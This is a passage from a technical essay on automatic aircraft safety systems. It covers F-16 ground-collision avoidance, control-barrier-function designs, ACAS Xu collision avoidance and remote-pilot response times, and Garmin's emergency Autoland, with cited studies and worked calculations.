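Altunkaya and Özkol report a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive". They define this mathematically as a recovery in which the aircraft just touches the edge of the buffer at its closest point to the ground, with at least one control command at its maximum until then. A gentler recovery can annoy a pilot even if the danger was real, because the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder.

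Recovering this late leaves little margin for error. In the 45-degree dive, the 5 g recovery starts about two seconds before the aircraft would hit level ground. An unexpected one-second delay would use up 145 metres, almost half the height needed for the pull-up, and only the buffer could absorb the loss.

### Twelve saves and the 98% claim

The published counts of aircraft and pilots saved have risen. Shapiro reported a fourth save in May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the system. Altunkaya and Özkol cite a total of seven aircraft and eight pilots up to 2019. An AFRL article published before the summer of 2022 gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

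Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. The page is undated, and part of its text still describes the F-35's introduction in June 2019 as upcoming. If the figure of seven aircraft by 2019 is right, the count must be newer than that text. AFRL says the system was introduced on the F-35 in 2019, and Lockheed Martin quotes a forecast that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of that fleet.

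Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. In the Arizona case, the instructor could not tell at first whether the system had recovered the jet or the student had woken up in time. Video from the student's head-up display showed that it was the system, although Lockheed Martin adds that the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Even so, probably few of these 13 pilots would have survived without the system. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had predicted that it would save ten pilots over the rest of the F-16's service life, and Lockheed Martin's count already exceeds that.

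AFRL also claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by controlled flight into terrain, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. It gives no calculation. The 12 saves cannot confirm the figure, because the success rate also depends on how many aircraft hit the ground with the system fitted and working. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 saves out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. Showing a rate of 98% with 95% confidence would take about 150 saves in a row.

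By the end of flight testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports over 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours and says that the crews flew dives modelled on typical F-16 accidents. 1,670 successes without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.2% in dives like those, but the tests didn't measure how often real accidents fall outside the tested conditions.

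Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, has said that the system "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 models that first received it. The laboratory helped develop the system, so a list of ground collisions since 2014, with the system's status in each, would be better evidence.

### What makes pilots trust it

*Trust* here means whether a pilot will leave the system on and let it finish a recovery. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, a case study of test pilots, found that their trust depended partly on the algorithm being free of nuisance activations. It also helped that the automatic recovery resembled what the pilots would have done themselves, and that training let them see the system work and check its reliability.

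These findings support the order of the tenets, since two of the three concern how the system behaves when the pilot is in no danger or knows how to recover. But test pilots are not typical users. They deliberately trigger many recoveries, while an ordinary squadron pilot may never experience one outside training and has to rely more on the system's reputation. A supervisor on the ground would have even less evidence to judge the system by, because they wouldn't feel the pull-up and might learn of it only afterwards, from a display.

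### Aircraft that cannot pull five g

Most aircraft can't perform the F-16's recovery. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. A light aeroplane also climbs slowly, so pulling up may not be enough to clear a mountain.

Suppose a light aeroplane is flying at 100 knots towards a ridge whose top is 300 metres above it. At a climb rate of 700 feet per minute, it needs 84 seconds and 4.3 kilometres to clear the ridge. A 90-degree turn at 30 degrees of bank takes 14 seconds and brings the aeroplane only about 470 metres closer to the ridge. If the ground to one side is clear, a system that can turn as well as climb can therefore wait about 75 seconds longer before acting than one that can only climb. More escape paths can partly make up for a weak pull-up, as LeClair and colleagues also concluded from their flight tests.

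US Air Force researchers have flight-tested versions with several escape paths on less agile aircraft. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (Trombetta, 2016) covers heavy aircraft, and *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) develops the approach further. NASA adapted the fighter software for small drones, and *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations and Flight Test* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) reports on flights with that version.

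*Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System (iGCAS)* (2016) describes a tablet app for private pilots that also uses NASA's improved algorithms. The app warns the pilot and can recommend escapes in several directions, but the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. A committee of RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, later recommended a voluntary awareness tool based on the NASA system, partly because it would raise no regulatory issues. That makes the tool quicker to introduce, but it would not help an unconscious pilot.

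LeClair and colleagues went further by connecting NASA's software to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle, which they tested in 53 flights. The aeroplane avoided the terrain when the crew re-created real fatal accidents, and the system rarely activated unnecessarily, even at 500 feet above the ground. The team also found "critical deficiencies" in the software and attributed some poor activations to system errors.

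Certification tests might not catch such problems. The crew judged some activations to be a nuisance, yet every activation in the campaign passed the nuisance test in the standard for terrain warning systems. That test is lenient enough to allow an alert about half a minute before the last chance to pull up in a cruise descent of 2,000 feet per minute, and more than two minutes before in a very shallow descent. A warning that early is tolerable, but few pilots would accept a computer taking the controls that early.

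Legal limits on autopilot use also restrict the system near the ground, where it is most useful. The flight manual supplement for one common autopilot on the Piper Cherokee requires the pilot to disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on an approach. LeClair and colleagues propose an exception for emergency functions, like the existing ones for automatic landing.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version of the same NASA system at the University of Tulsa. The researchers connected it to their own recovery autopilot and ran more than 60,000 simulated cases, in which it prevented 98.5% of crashes and failed to prevent about 900. The success rate is similar to AFRL's 98%, but it is for a different aircraft and different software, and it depends on which situations the simulation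 included.

To measure how often the system would take over needlessly, the team replayed more than 8,000 real flights using the position reports that aircraft broadcast. It would have done so on over 30% of the flights, most often near airports. The flights totaled a little over 3,000 hours, so there was at least one needless takeover about every 75 minutes. Practice emergency landings and touch-and-go landings set the system off, as did errors in the recorded altitude. The altitude errors would not necessarily happen on board, where the computer has better data, so the true rate may be lower.

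That seems hard to reconcile with the low nuisance in the flight trial. The trial was small, its crew chose what to fly, and the two teams may have used different versions or settings of the software. The Tulsa flights better represent ordinary flying, and on that evidence the software was good at preventing crashes but not yet ready to take control from private pilots. Hook and colleagues also call for more tuning.

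### Blending the commands

Auto-GCAS works like a switch, with either the pilot or the computer in control. Newer designs change the pilot's command only as much as they need to. Many of them use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The controller allows only commands that keep the number from falling below zero. If *b* is the height above the buffer, a simple version of the condition is

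$$\ddot b+k_1\dot b+k_0 b\ge 0$$

where one dot means rate of change, two dots mean acceleration, and the designer chooses the constants *k*₁ and *k*₀. When the aircraft is high, the condition permits a steep descent. As it gets lower, the permitted descent becomes gentler.

The constants determine how early the controller intervenes. For an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, setting *k*₁ = 2 and *k*₀ = 1 makes it intervene 200 metres above the buffer, with an upward acceleration that peaks at about 3.8 g. With *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₀ = 0.25, it intervenes at 400 metres and the acceleration peaks at about 1.9 g. Both settings keep the aircraft out of the buffer, but fighter pilots would probably find the second intrusive.

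Altunkaya and Özkol therefore adjust their controller to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, so that it acts late and hard in many different dives. The controller doesn't need to predict a whole escape path, which saves computing time, and a second barrier keeps its commands within the aircraft's limits. It kept a simulated F-16 from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. Altunkaya and Özkol report no nuisance activations, but the design has not yet been tested in flight.

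A related design has flown. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on the VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. Guardrails does predict an escape. It calculates what would happen over the next τ seconds if the aircraft began a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and finds the smallest margin

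$$h_I=\min\Big\{h_b(x_\tau),\ \min_{0\le t\le\tau}h(x_t)\Big\}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the predicted state of the aircraft after *t* seconds, *h* is its distance from the limit, and *h*_b is positive if the manoeuvre has brought it to a condition it can safely maintain. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gives more weight to the backup manoeuvre. In its simplest form the blend is

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

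with λ rising from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. If the pilot is pushing over at 0 g and the backup manoeuvre calls for 3 g, a λ of 0.5 produces 1.5 g.

The team flew 14 test scenarios on five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, with limits on g, maximum and minimum altitude, and where the aircraft could go. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. However, the altitude floor was a fixed limit, which is much simpler than a mountain range, and 14 scenarios are far fewer than the 1,670 recoveries in the Auto-GCAS tests.

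It is less clear whether pilots would prefer blending. Singletary and colleagues argue that sudden switching is disruptive and more conservative than necessary. But a blended system starts to change the pilot's commands before the last moment, and a pilot may find it harder to tell who is flying. A remote pilot's input to the blend is also out of date by the length of the link delay. Guardrails could still keep the aircraft safe, since the backup manoeuvre and the margin come from the onboard computer, but the pilot would see the response late and might push harder against it.

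### With nobody on board

Auto-GCAS acts late mainly to avoid interrupting a pilot who is flying low on purpose. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to startle or injure, and its computer often knows the planned route, including any low passes. It could therefore start its escape earlier and fly it more gently. In the barrier example, starting 200 metres higher halved the acceleration. An earlier start would also allow for errors in the terrain map and let an ordinary autopilot fly the escape.

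Delaying the automatic escape until the last moment is also less useful when the pilot is on the ground. A fighter pilot may be about to pull up and can do so until the last second, but a remote pilot's command sent that late would not arrive in time. Given the response times assumed in the previous section, a remote pilot would need an alert perhaps 20 seconds before the automatic escape to have a real chance of acting first, and alerting that early may produce a great many alerts over rough terrain.

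The aircraft should not act too early. The further ahead the computer predicts, the less accurate the prediction, so it needs a larger buffer and will turn the aircraft away from terrain it would have missed. A drone that inspects cliffs or power lines would be of little use if it could not fly near them. An unnecessary climb can also take an aircraft into the path of another. "Do not interfere" therefore still matters, but here it protects the aircraft's task and the traffic around it.

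One solution would be to use two layers of protection. Route-planning software would keep the aircraft well away from terrain with small, early changes, and an independent system would make a hard escape maneuver if the first layer failed. The second layer could still act late, because it would seldom need to act. It should not share the planner's position estimate or terrain map without some independent check, or one error could make both layers fail.

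The end of the manoeuvre would need more thought than on a fighter, because there is no pilot to take back control, and the supervisor may be busy or the link may be down. If the aircraft resumes a planned route that led it towards a hillside, it will turn back to the same hillside and escape again, perhaps repeatedly until it runs out of fuel. A climb on a clear heading, as LeClair and colleagues recommend for private aeroplanes, gives the computer or the supervisor time to find a new route.

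## Automatic avoidance of other aircraft

Unlike terrain, another aircraft may turn, climb or descend while a computer is working out how to avoid it. Its pilot may also be trying to prevent the collision, and if both aircraft climb, they can still collide. A traffic system therefore has to predict the other aircraft's movements from imperfect measurements and, where possible, coordinate with it on which way each will go.

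Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tells pilots to climb or descend. It exchanges messages with the other aircraft's system so that their instructions don't conflict. The FAA has developed the ACAS X family to replace it. ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. Either a remote pilot or the autopilot can carry out its instructions.

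### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

The system must first find the other aircraft. "Cooperative" aircraft broadcast their position or answer radio interrogation, so the system can track them tens of miles away. To detect aircraft that do neither, the uncrewed aircraft needs its own radar. Bleakley and Sunil, in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, give the minimum standard as a range of about six nautical miles, covering 110 degrees to either side of the nose and 15 degrees up or down. The radar may therefore miss an aircraft that approaches from behind or from steeply above.

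Both kinds of measurement contain errors, so the system can't know exactly what situation it is in. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, explain that ACAS Xu treats the encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the type of model behind the wait map described earlier, except that the computer has only an uncertain estimate of the current situation. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the model assigns a value

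$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *R* is the immediate reward (usually a penalty) and *P* is the probability that the next situation is *s*′. A collision carries a very large penalty, and an unnecessary instruction carries a small one. The developers solve this equation before the aircraft ever flies, using dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to the decisions that lead to them. The results fill about 5 GB of lookup tables.

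In flight, the computer only has to look up the values and weight them by its uncertainty. If *b(s)* is the probability that the aircraft is in situation *s*, then in simplified form it chooses the action with the largest

$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely below and a 20% chance that it is climbing into a conflict. Doing nothing is worth 0 if it passes below and −200 if it climbs, while ordering a climb is worth −5 and −20. Weighted by probability, doing nothing is worth −40 and ordering a climb is worth −8, so the system orders a climb, even though the aircraft would probably have missed each other. With these invented numbers, it would do so whenever the chance of a conflict exceeded about 2.7%. Many advisories will therefore look unnecessary afterwards, even when the system is working perfectly.

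The chosen action may be a resolution advisory (RA). A vertical RA gives a rate of climb or descent, a horizontal RA gives a heading, and a combined one, which NASA calls "blended", gives both.

The size of the tables once seemed a problem for aircraft computers. In the 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to approximate an early version of the tables in a few megabytes. Guy Katz and colleagues then used the program Reluplex, published in 2017, to prove certain properties of these networks, for example that they would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and closing. The networks became a common test problem for verification software, but the standardised ACAS Xu that Stroeve and Kroon describe still uses the tables.

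### First guidance, then an order

ACAS Xu has two stages. The first helps the remote pilot stay "well clear" of other traffic, and only the second produces RAs. In the NASA studies, staying well clear means avoiding a zone 4,000 feet to each side and 450 feet above and below, plus a buffer of about 35 seconds before the closest approach. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues put the well-clear alert at roughly 90 seconds before the closest approach and the RA at roughly 30.

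During the first stage, the display marks headings and altitudes to avoid in yellow, and the pilot chooses among the rest. Under instrument flight rules, the pilot normally asks the air traffic controller before manoeuvring. With an RA, the pilot has to carry out the displayed manoeuvre within 5 seconds and tell the controller afterwards. If the system then changes the RA, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to carry out the new one.

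In a NASA simulation in June 2019, 16 active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft took about 17 seconds on average to send a manoeuvre after a well-clear alert (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief*). They were fast enough against cooperative traffic, losing the required separation in only about 5% of the encounters that began with such an alert.

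When only the radar could detect the other aircraft, pilots often had no time for judgement. The alert lasted an average of 16 seconds before it became an RA, and in 37 of 65 encounters it did so before the pilot had manoeuvred. These encounters were harder than usual because they were all head-on with a high closing speed. Even so, the time a pilot has to think depends heavily on the sensor, and a longer-range radar might improve human control more than a better display would.

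Six of the nine losses of separation against cooperative traffic happened because of an error in the ground station's display. The station converted safe rates of climb or descent into altitudes and wrongly showed some altitudes as safe, so the pilots made reasonable choices from incorrect information.

Stroeve and Kroon found a different weakness in the well-clear guidance, which uses the positions and speeds of the aircraft but not their planned routes. In some of their simulated encounters, two uncrewed aircraft repeatedly turned away from each other and back towards their courses, and never reached their destinations. The simulated pilots followed the guidance exactly, whereas a real pilot would probably notice the pattern and ask the controller for another route. Aircraft that followed the guidance automatically might keep repeating the turns. Stroeve and Kroon's own design, which plans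 both routes together, avoided the problem in the same encounters, but it assumes that the aircraft can exchange their plans instantly.

### What the standards require

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish the ACAS Xu specification as DO-386 and ED-275. It covers tracking, conflict detection, guidance and alerting, but these functions don't determine whether the aircraft may fly an RA by itself. According to Smith and colleagues, RTCA's performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems assumes that a human responds to well-clear alerts and makes automating RAs optional.

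Even RAs are optional for an uncrewed aircraft. Bleakley and Sunil list several classes of equipment in the standard. Class 1 provides well-clear guidance and can suggest ways to avoid a collision, Class 2 adds TCAS II, and Class 3 uses ACAS Xu. TCAS II gives only vertical RAs and only against cooperative aircraft, while ACAS Xu can also give RAs against traffic that only the radar detects.

| Mode | Who starts the manoeuvre | Status |
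|---|---|---|
| Manual response to a well-clear alert | The remote pilot | The standard assumes it |
| Manual response to an RA | The remote pilot | Permitted |
| Automatic RA with override | The aircraft, unless the pilot disengages the function | Optional |
| Automatic RA only if the pilot does not respond or the link is down | The pilot first, then the aircraft | One way to use the option |
| Automatic return to course | The aircraft, after the conflict | Under study, with draft requirements in 2018–19 |

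In *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, a review for NASA, Scheff (2018) reports that RTCA's committee defines automated collision avoidance as a system that reacts to a resolution advisory (RA) without input from the pilot. Scheff divides the function into six steps: the system receives the RA, alerts the remote pilot, allows time to intervene "if appropriate", sends commands to the flight controls, lets the pilot monitor the manoeuvre and reports when it is complete. The main design choice is in the third step, because a system that must act within 5 seconds can give the pilot very little time to intervene.

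Companies that Scheff interviewed complained that the standards contained too few performance figures to design against. Several companies took requirements from crewed aviation instead. Few had built an automatic return to course, although an aircraft needs a course to follow after every avoidance manoeuvre.

Crewed aviation also offers a precedent for following resolution advisories automatically. In 2009 European regulators certified an Airbus autopilot for the A380 that can fly TCAS resolution advisories, and the crew can disconnect it and take over. Bleakley and Sunil argue that connecting TCAS to the autopilot is even more useful in an uncrewed aircraft, because the link delay adds to the remote pilot's reaction time and because the automatic response still works when the link has failed.

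### How fast remote pilots respond

NASA first tested whether remote pilots could meet the time limits by entering the manoeuvre themselves. Rorie, Sadler and colleagues (2019), in *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*, sat five pilots of crewed aircraft at a ground station and showed them scripted RAs. The pilots had no background traffic, controllers or other tasks to distract them. Even so, their average response time met the 5-second limit only for vertical RAs, which were simpler to enter.

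In the larger simulation of June 2019, NASA therefore had the ground station fill in the manoeuvre automatically, so the pilot only had to click "Send". But these pilots also had to talk to controllers, answer chat messages and deal with system failures, which made their job harder in other ways.

| Task | Average time until the pilot sent the manoeuvre | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a horizontal RA by hand | 7.42 s | – |
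| Enter a vertical RA by hand | 4.52 s | – |
| Enter a combined RA by hand | 9.08 s | – |
| Send a pre-filled first RA | 2.89 s | 97% within 5 s |
| Send a pre-filled later RA | 2.68 s | 70% within 2.5 s |

The figures for pre-filled RAs come from 207 encounters and the others from a much smaller test with different pilots, so part of the difference could have other causes. But the second part of the preliminary study, with five active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft, suggests that most of the difference came from data entry. When these pilots flew the RAs manually, they began to respond after 2.23 seconds on average but did not send the manoeuvre until 6.13 seconds. They spent the nearly four seconds in between entering the advisory's instructions into the ground station.

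In the earlier worked example, which has a two-second link delay, pre-filling cuts the time a human needs to match the automation's 99% success rate from about 21 seconds to about 8. The 8-second figure comes from a lognormal distribution that fits the pre-filled results (a mean of 2.89 seconds, with 97% under 5 seconds). If the 5-second limit also had to cover the link delay, only about 60% of the responses would arrive in time.

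These times also come from people who were controlling a single aircraft and expecting conflicts. A supervisor of four aircraft might first have to find the right display, and the study did not measure how much time that would add.

Later RAs caused more trouble than the first. The original software could change the target heading as often as once a second, so the researchers limited changes to one every five seconds. Even then, a horizontal RA went through an average of four or five headings. The pilots followed 88 to 98% of the first horizontal RAs but only 51% of the later ones. Many were already turning in the right direction and saw no reason to send another heading. NASA tried revised logic in a brief follow-up with a researcher as the pilot. An RA then typically went through three or four headings, and the first change came after about 11 seconds.

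### Whether a click is a decision

Monk and colleagues conclude that pre-filling let the pilots largely meet the time limits "while remaining in the loop". The aircraft would not manoeuvre unless the pilot clicked. But the tables had already determined the manoeuvre, the rules required the pilot to follow it, and the pilot had about three seconds to hear the alert, look at the screen and click. That left hardly any time to compare the pre-filled climb with a turn.

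A click could still count as a decision if the pilot could recognise a bad advisory and refuse it. The simulation gives only indirect evidence that pilots can do this. They withheld some responses, mostly to repeated heading changes, and often had a sensible reason. They also followed 64 of 68 vertical RAs. But the scripted encounters contained no deliberately wrong advisories, so nobody knows how many the pilots would have caught. An experiment that mixed a few false RAs with real ones would test this much better than response times do.

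Pilots are more likely to have a good reason to refuse a resolution advisory when they have information that the software lacks. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues tested six helicopter pilots with ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for rotorcraft, in a moving simulator with an outside view. In most conditions, the pilots failed to comply fully with 10 to 18% of advisories. The rate rose to 40% when they were hovering with the configuration meant mainly for remote pilots, because the system ordered descents close to the ground. A remote pilot without an outside view would have to notice that danger from an altitude figure or a map.

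Requiring a click also delays the manoeuvre until the pilot responds. Automatic execution with an override lets the pilot refuse without making the aircraft wait. If the pilot stops an unnecessary climb after three seconds, an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute has moved at most 50 feet. If the climb is necessary, waiting three seconds for consent loses up to 50 feet of separation that the aircraft may need. Unless the ground or a third aircraft is very close, it is usually better to start the manoeuvre and let the pilot stop it.

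A remote pilot can also miss an RA. In one of Bleakley and Sunil's simulations, an airliner descended by mistake towards a large uncrewed aircraft. The remote pilot, who knew from the briefing that this conflict was coming, began a left turn in response to a well-clear alert. A few seconds later, TCAS issued an RA to monitor vertical speed. He didn't notice it, mistook the red symbol for another well-clear warning and kept turning.

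This did no harm, because that RA required no manoeuvre and the airliner's pilot followed an instruction to climb. The turn even increased the distance between the aircraft. But it took the uncrewed aircraft three miles off course and surprised the controller, who expected a vertical manoeuvre. In crowded airspace, a detour of that size could have led to a new conflict.

### When the automation silently fails

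The preliminary study also included NASA's first trial of automatic RAs. The five pilots of uncrewed aircraft flew in four conditions, one manual and three with different amounts of automation and sound. In the automatic conditions, the aircraft started to manoeuvre as soon as the system issued an RA, and the pilot could disengage the function at any time.

The researchers also staged one failure in each automated trial. The display showed that automatic avoidance had engaged, but the aircraft did not manoeuvre and no alarm sounded. Sadler (2019) had predicted in the plan for the experiment, *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*, that pilots would be slow to notice this. They took 6.5 seconds to notice, and then had to disengage the automation and enter the manoeuvre by hand. As a result, they sent it an average of 14.93 seconds after the RA, compared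 with 6.13 seconds when they flew manually throughout.

The simulated aircraft climbed at 1,000 feet per minute, so the extra 8.8 seconds could leave it almost 150 feet lower. NASA's studies define a near mid-air collision as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who relies on the automation can therefore be worse off than one who never had it.

Automation that normally acts within one second has a shorter average delay than a pilot with a pre-filled command, unless it silently fails in more than about one in seven resolution advisories. Any automation fit to fly should fail far less often. But average delay is the wrong measure, because a single 15-second delay can be fatal no matter how quickly the automation responds at other times.

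The real delay after a failure might also be longer than 15 seconds. Each trial had eight RAs and one failure among them, so the pilots had reason to watch for the next one. A supervisor who has seen the automation work for five years would probably look away sooner. The test had only five pilots, no background traffic and no other tasks, so its times are probably close to the best case.

All five pilots still found the automation useful, but they wanted clearer signs that it was engaged and an alarm when it failed. The alarm should be fairly easy to build, since a computer can compare the ordered climb with the measured one and detect within a second or two that the aircraft has not started to climb. The ground station could then immediately show a pre-filled command, which would remove most of the 6.5 seconds and most of the typing.

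The pilots also disliked how the override worked. While automatic avoidance was engaged, they had to click "Disengage" before they could change a turn during a horizontal RA or a climb during a vertical one. NASA had added this step to stop pilots from contradicting an RA by accident. Four of the five found it too cumbersome, and one said, "I don't like being locked out." They wanted any new command to act as an override. As a compromise, Rorie and colleagues suggest letting pilots enter a command against the RA if they confirm it. That seems reasonable when the automation is working, but the confirmation step would waste time after a failure.

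### Automatic advisories in helicopters

Later NASA studies tested automatic RAs with people on board. Smith and colleagues had 12 helicopter pilots fly a stationary cockpit simulator with ACAS Xr. ACAS Xr does not fly the aircraft, so NASA wrote software to turn its advisories into manoeuvres. The software began each manoeuvre within one second. When the pilots responded manually with a control stick, they took 2.05 seconds on average to begin.

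That one-second advantage made almost no difference to safety. Aircraft lost well-clear separation in 65 of 120 manual encounters and 68 of 120 automatic ones. There was one severe loss in each condition and no near mid-air collision in either. The high rates of lost separation were expected because pilots had to ignore well-clear alerts and wait for an RA.

Automation therefore brings little benefit to an alert pilot with a hand on the stick. Smith and colleagues caution that 2.05 seconds is probably about as fast as pilots can respond, because those in the study faced one resolution advisory (RA) after another and had little else to do. The case for automatic RAs depends on people who respond more slowly, including almost anyone on the ground.

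The pilots disengaged the automatic RA in 8 of the 120 encounters, most often because the helicopter was near terrain, which this version of ACAS Xr did not take into account. They disengaged the automatic return to course more often, in 14 encounters. The autopilot sometimes tried to return to its route by continuing the turn through a full circle, which could put the helicopter back on a collision course with the aircraft it had just avoided.

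The return was also risky when pilots flew it. All four severe losses of separation in the study happened because a pilot tried to go back to the route too early. Two of them occurred in a separate set of trials where pilots responded to well-clear alerts. Designers should probably give the return as much attention as the escape. The return is also less urgent than the escape, so a supervisor could approve it if one were available, as Rorie and colleagues suggested after their test with remote pilots. Pilots in that test had asked for more predictable returns so that they could tell the controller what the aircraft was about to do.

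In October 2023, NASA flight-tested ACAS Xr over Long Island Sound, using two modified Sikorsky helicopters. Rorie and Smith, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, describe 33 planned encounters, 12 of them set up for automatic resolution advisories (RAs). The pilots never overrode an RA, but they objected to three. One commanded a 122-degree turn that took the helicopter in the same direction as the aircraft it was avoiding. The other two commanded a climb, then level flight, then another climb, which made the pilots doubt the system's reliability.

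The lack of overrides doesn't show that the pilots would always have trusted the system. The helicopters flew at 1,500 feet or higher over water, so terrain was not a concern, and the planned paths kept them apart even if nobody manoeuvred. Rorie and Smith add that the pilots could see the other helicopter and knew they were in a formal test. In those circumstances, pilots may let a strange advisory continue so they can see what happens. The test conductor did stop one encounter, in which ACAS Xr ordered the helicopter to level off while the other helicopter was still descending towards it.

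The automation failed once. ACAS Xr cancelled the turn in a combined RA, but the software that translated its orders kept the helicopter turning. The pilot on board noticed and reported it over the radio, and the team soon found a fix. Twelve encounters are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the failure shows that the software between the advisory and the flight controls can go wrong even when the advisory is correct. A remote pilot would have had to notice the problem on a display, and the pilots in the earlier experiment needed 6.5 seconds to see that an ordered manoeuvre wasn't happening.

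Workload also slowed the pilots' manual responses in the flight test. At cruising speed, they responded to RAs from the standard collision-avoidance configuration in 2 seconds in the two encounters that measured this. At 20 knots, where they had to set up the encounter by hand and speed up during the escape, they took an average of 6.67 seconds across three encounters. One pilot was so busy that he missed a well-clear alert and waited for the RA. The samples are tiny, but the responses came from highly trained test pilots in the cockpit who knew that a conflict was coming.

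### Avoiding traffic without a link

When the command link fails, the remote pilot also loses the traffic display, so the aircraft must itself follow the resolution advisory from its collision-avoidance system or do nothing.

Bleakley and Sunil simulated this near Rotterdam with a model of the SkyGuardian, a large turboprop aircraft made by General Atomics, which funded the research. The aircraft carried TCAS II rather than ACAS Xu. It lost its link soon after take-off, set its transponder to the lost-link code and headed for a holding point at 3,000 feet. On the way it met a Boeing 737 whose pilot ignored his own RA, as the researchers had instructed. The uncrewed aircraft automatically descended to avoid the 737, then climbed back to 3,000 feet and continued.

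The approach controller saw all this on his screen because the simulator showed him the RA that the aircraft was following, a feature Dutch controllers did not have in real life. The remote pilot had telephoned the controller about 20 seconds after losing the link, but nobody told the pilot about the conflict, and he learned of it only later. He said he would have wanted to know in case the link came back during the manoeuvre. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that controllers tell the remote pilot by telephone when they have time, which they may not have during a conflict.

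The participants also discussed what the aircraft should do after the RA. If it stayed at its new altitude, it might be outside controlled airspace or between two standard levels, in which case the controller would have to keep other traffic away from both levels. Returning to the approved altitude could bring back the conflict, but TCAS could respond again, and the controller could move the other aircraft. The group preferred an automatic return because it was more predictable. Bleakley and Sunil recommend making it the standard behaviour for aircraft without a link.

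This judgement came from a small group (three retired controllers, one remote pilot and the five pilots who flew the other simulated aircraft) after a single type of encounter. It is still plausible, because a controller who can't talk to an aircraft has to rely on knowing what it will do next. The remote pilots in NASA's test had a different preference: they wanted more control over the return. Someone can approve and coordinate the return while the link works, but once the link is lost, waiting for approval would only make the aircraft harder to predict.

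An aircraft that flies only RAs automatically still loses a layer of protection when the link fails, because the standard relies on a human to respond to well-clear alerts. The aircraft in the simulation therefore continued towards the 737 until the last-resort system acted. TCAS II cannot act against an aircraft without a transponder, but ACAS Xu can if the radar detects the aircraft in time. Automating the well-clear manoeuvres during lost link would restore the earlier layer, but controllers would then have to deal with an aircraft that leaves its expected route more often and without explanation.

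## Automatic emergency landing, diversion and parachute release

An aircraft that has avoided a hillside or another aeroplane still has to land. This usually takes several minutes or more, so a healthy pilot has time to choose an airport and talk to a controller. Designers therefore automate emergency landings mainly for flights that no human can command, because the pilot has collapsed or the command link has failed. The main exception is an aircraft that may fall within seconds, such as a drone whose motor has stopped.

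In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before the jet crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, that accident inspired the avionics maker Garmin to develop Emergency Autoland, which takes over from an incapacitated pilot and lands the aircraft. Few passengers could count on landing an aircraft themselves, though some have. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A, a twin turboprop, after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest.

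### How Garmin Autoland works

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. The Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, has several of these buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). The system can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding to prompts. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the automation levels it, then checks whether anyone is in control.

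The third trigger is a loss of cabin pressure. Pressurised aircraft with Autoland also have an emergency descent mode, which by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where the air is easier to breathe. The manufacturer can change these settings. Accounts differ slightly on what happens next. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes a check for pilot input after the descent, with Autoland taking over if there is none. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice, describes Autoland as taking over unless somebody has switched the descent mode off.

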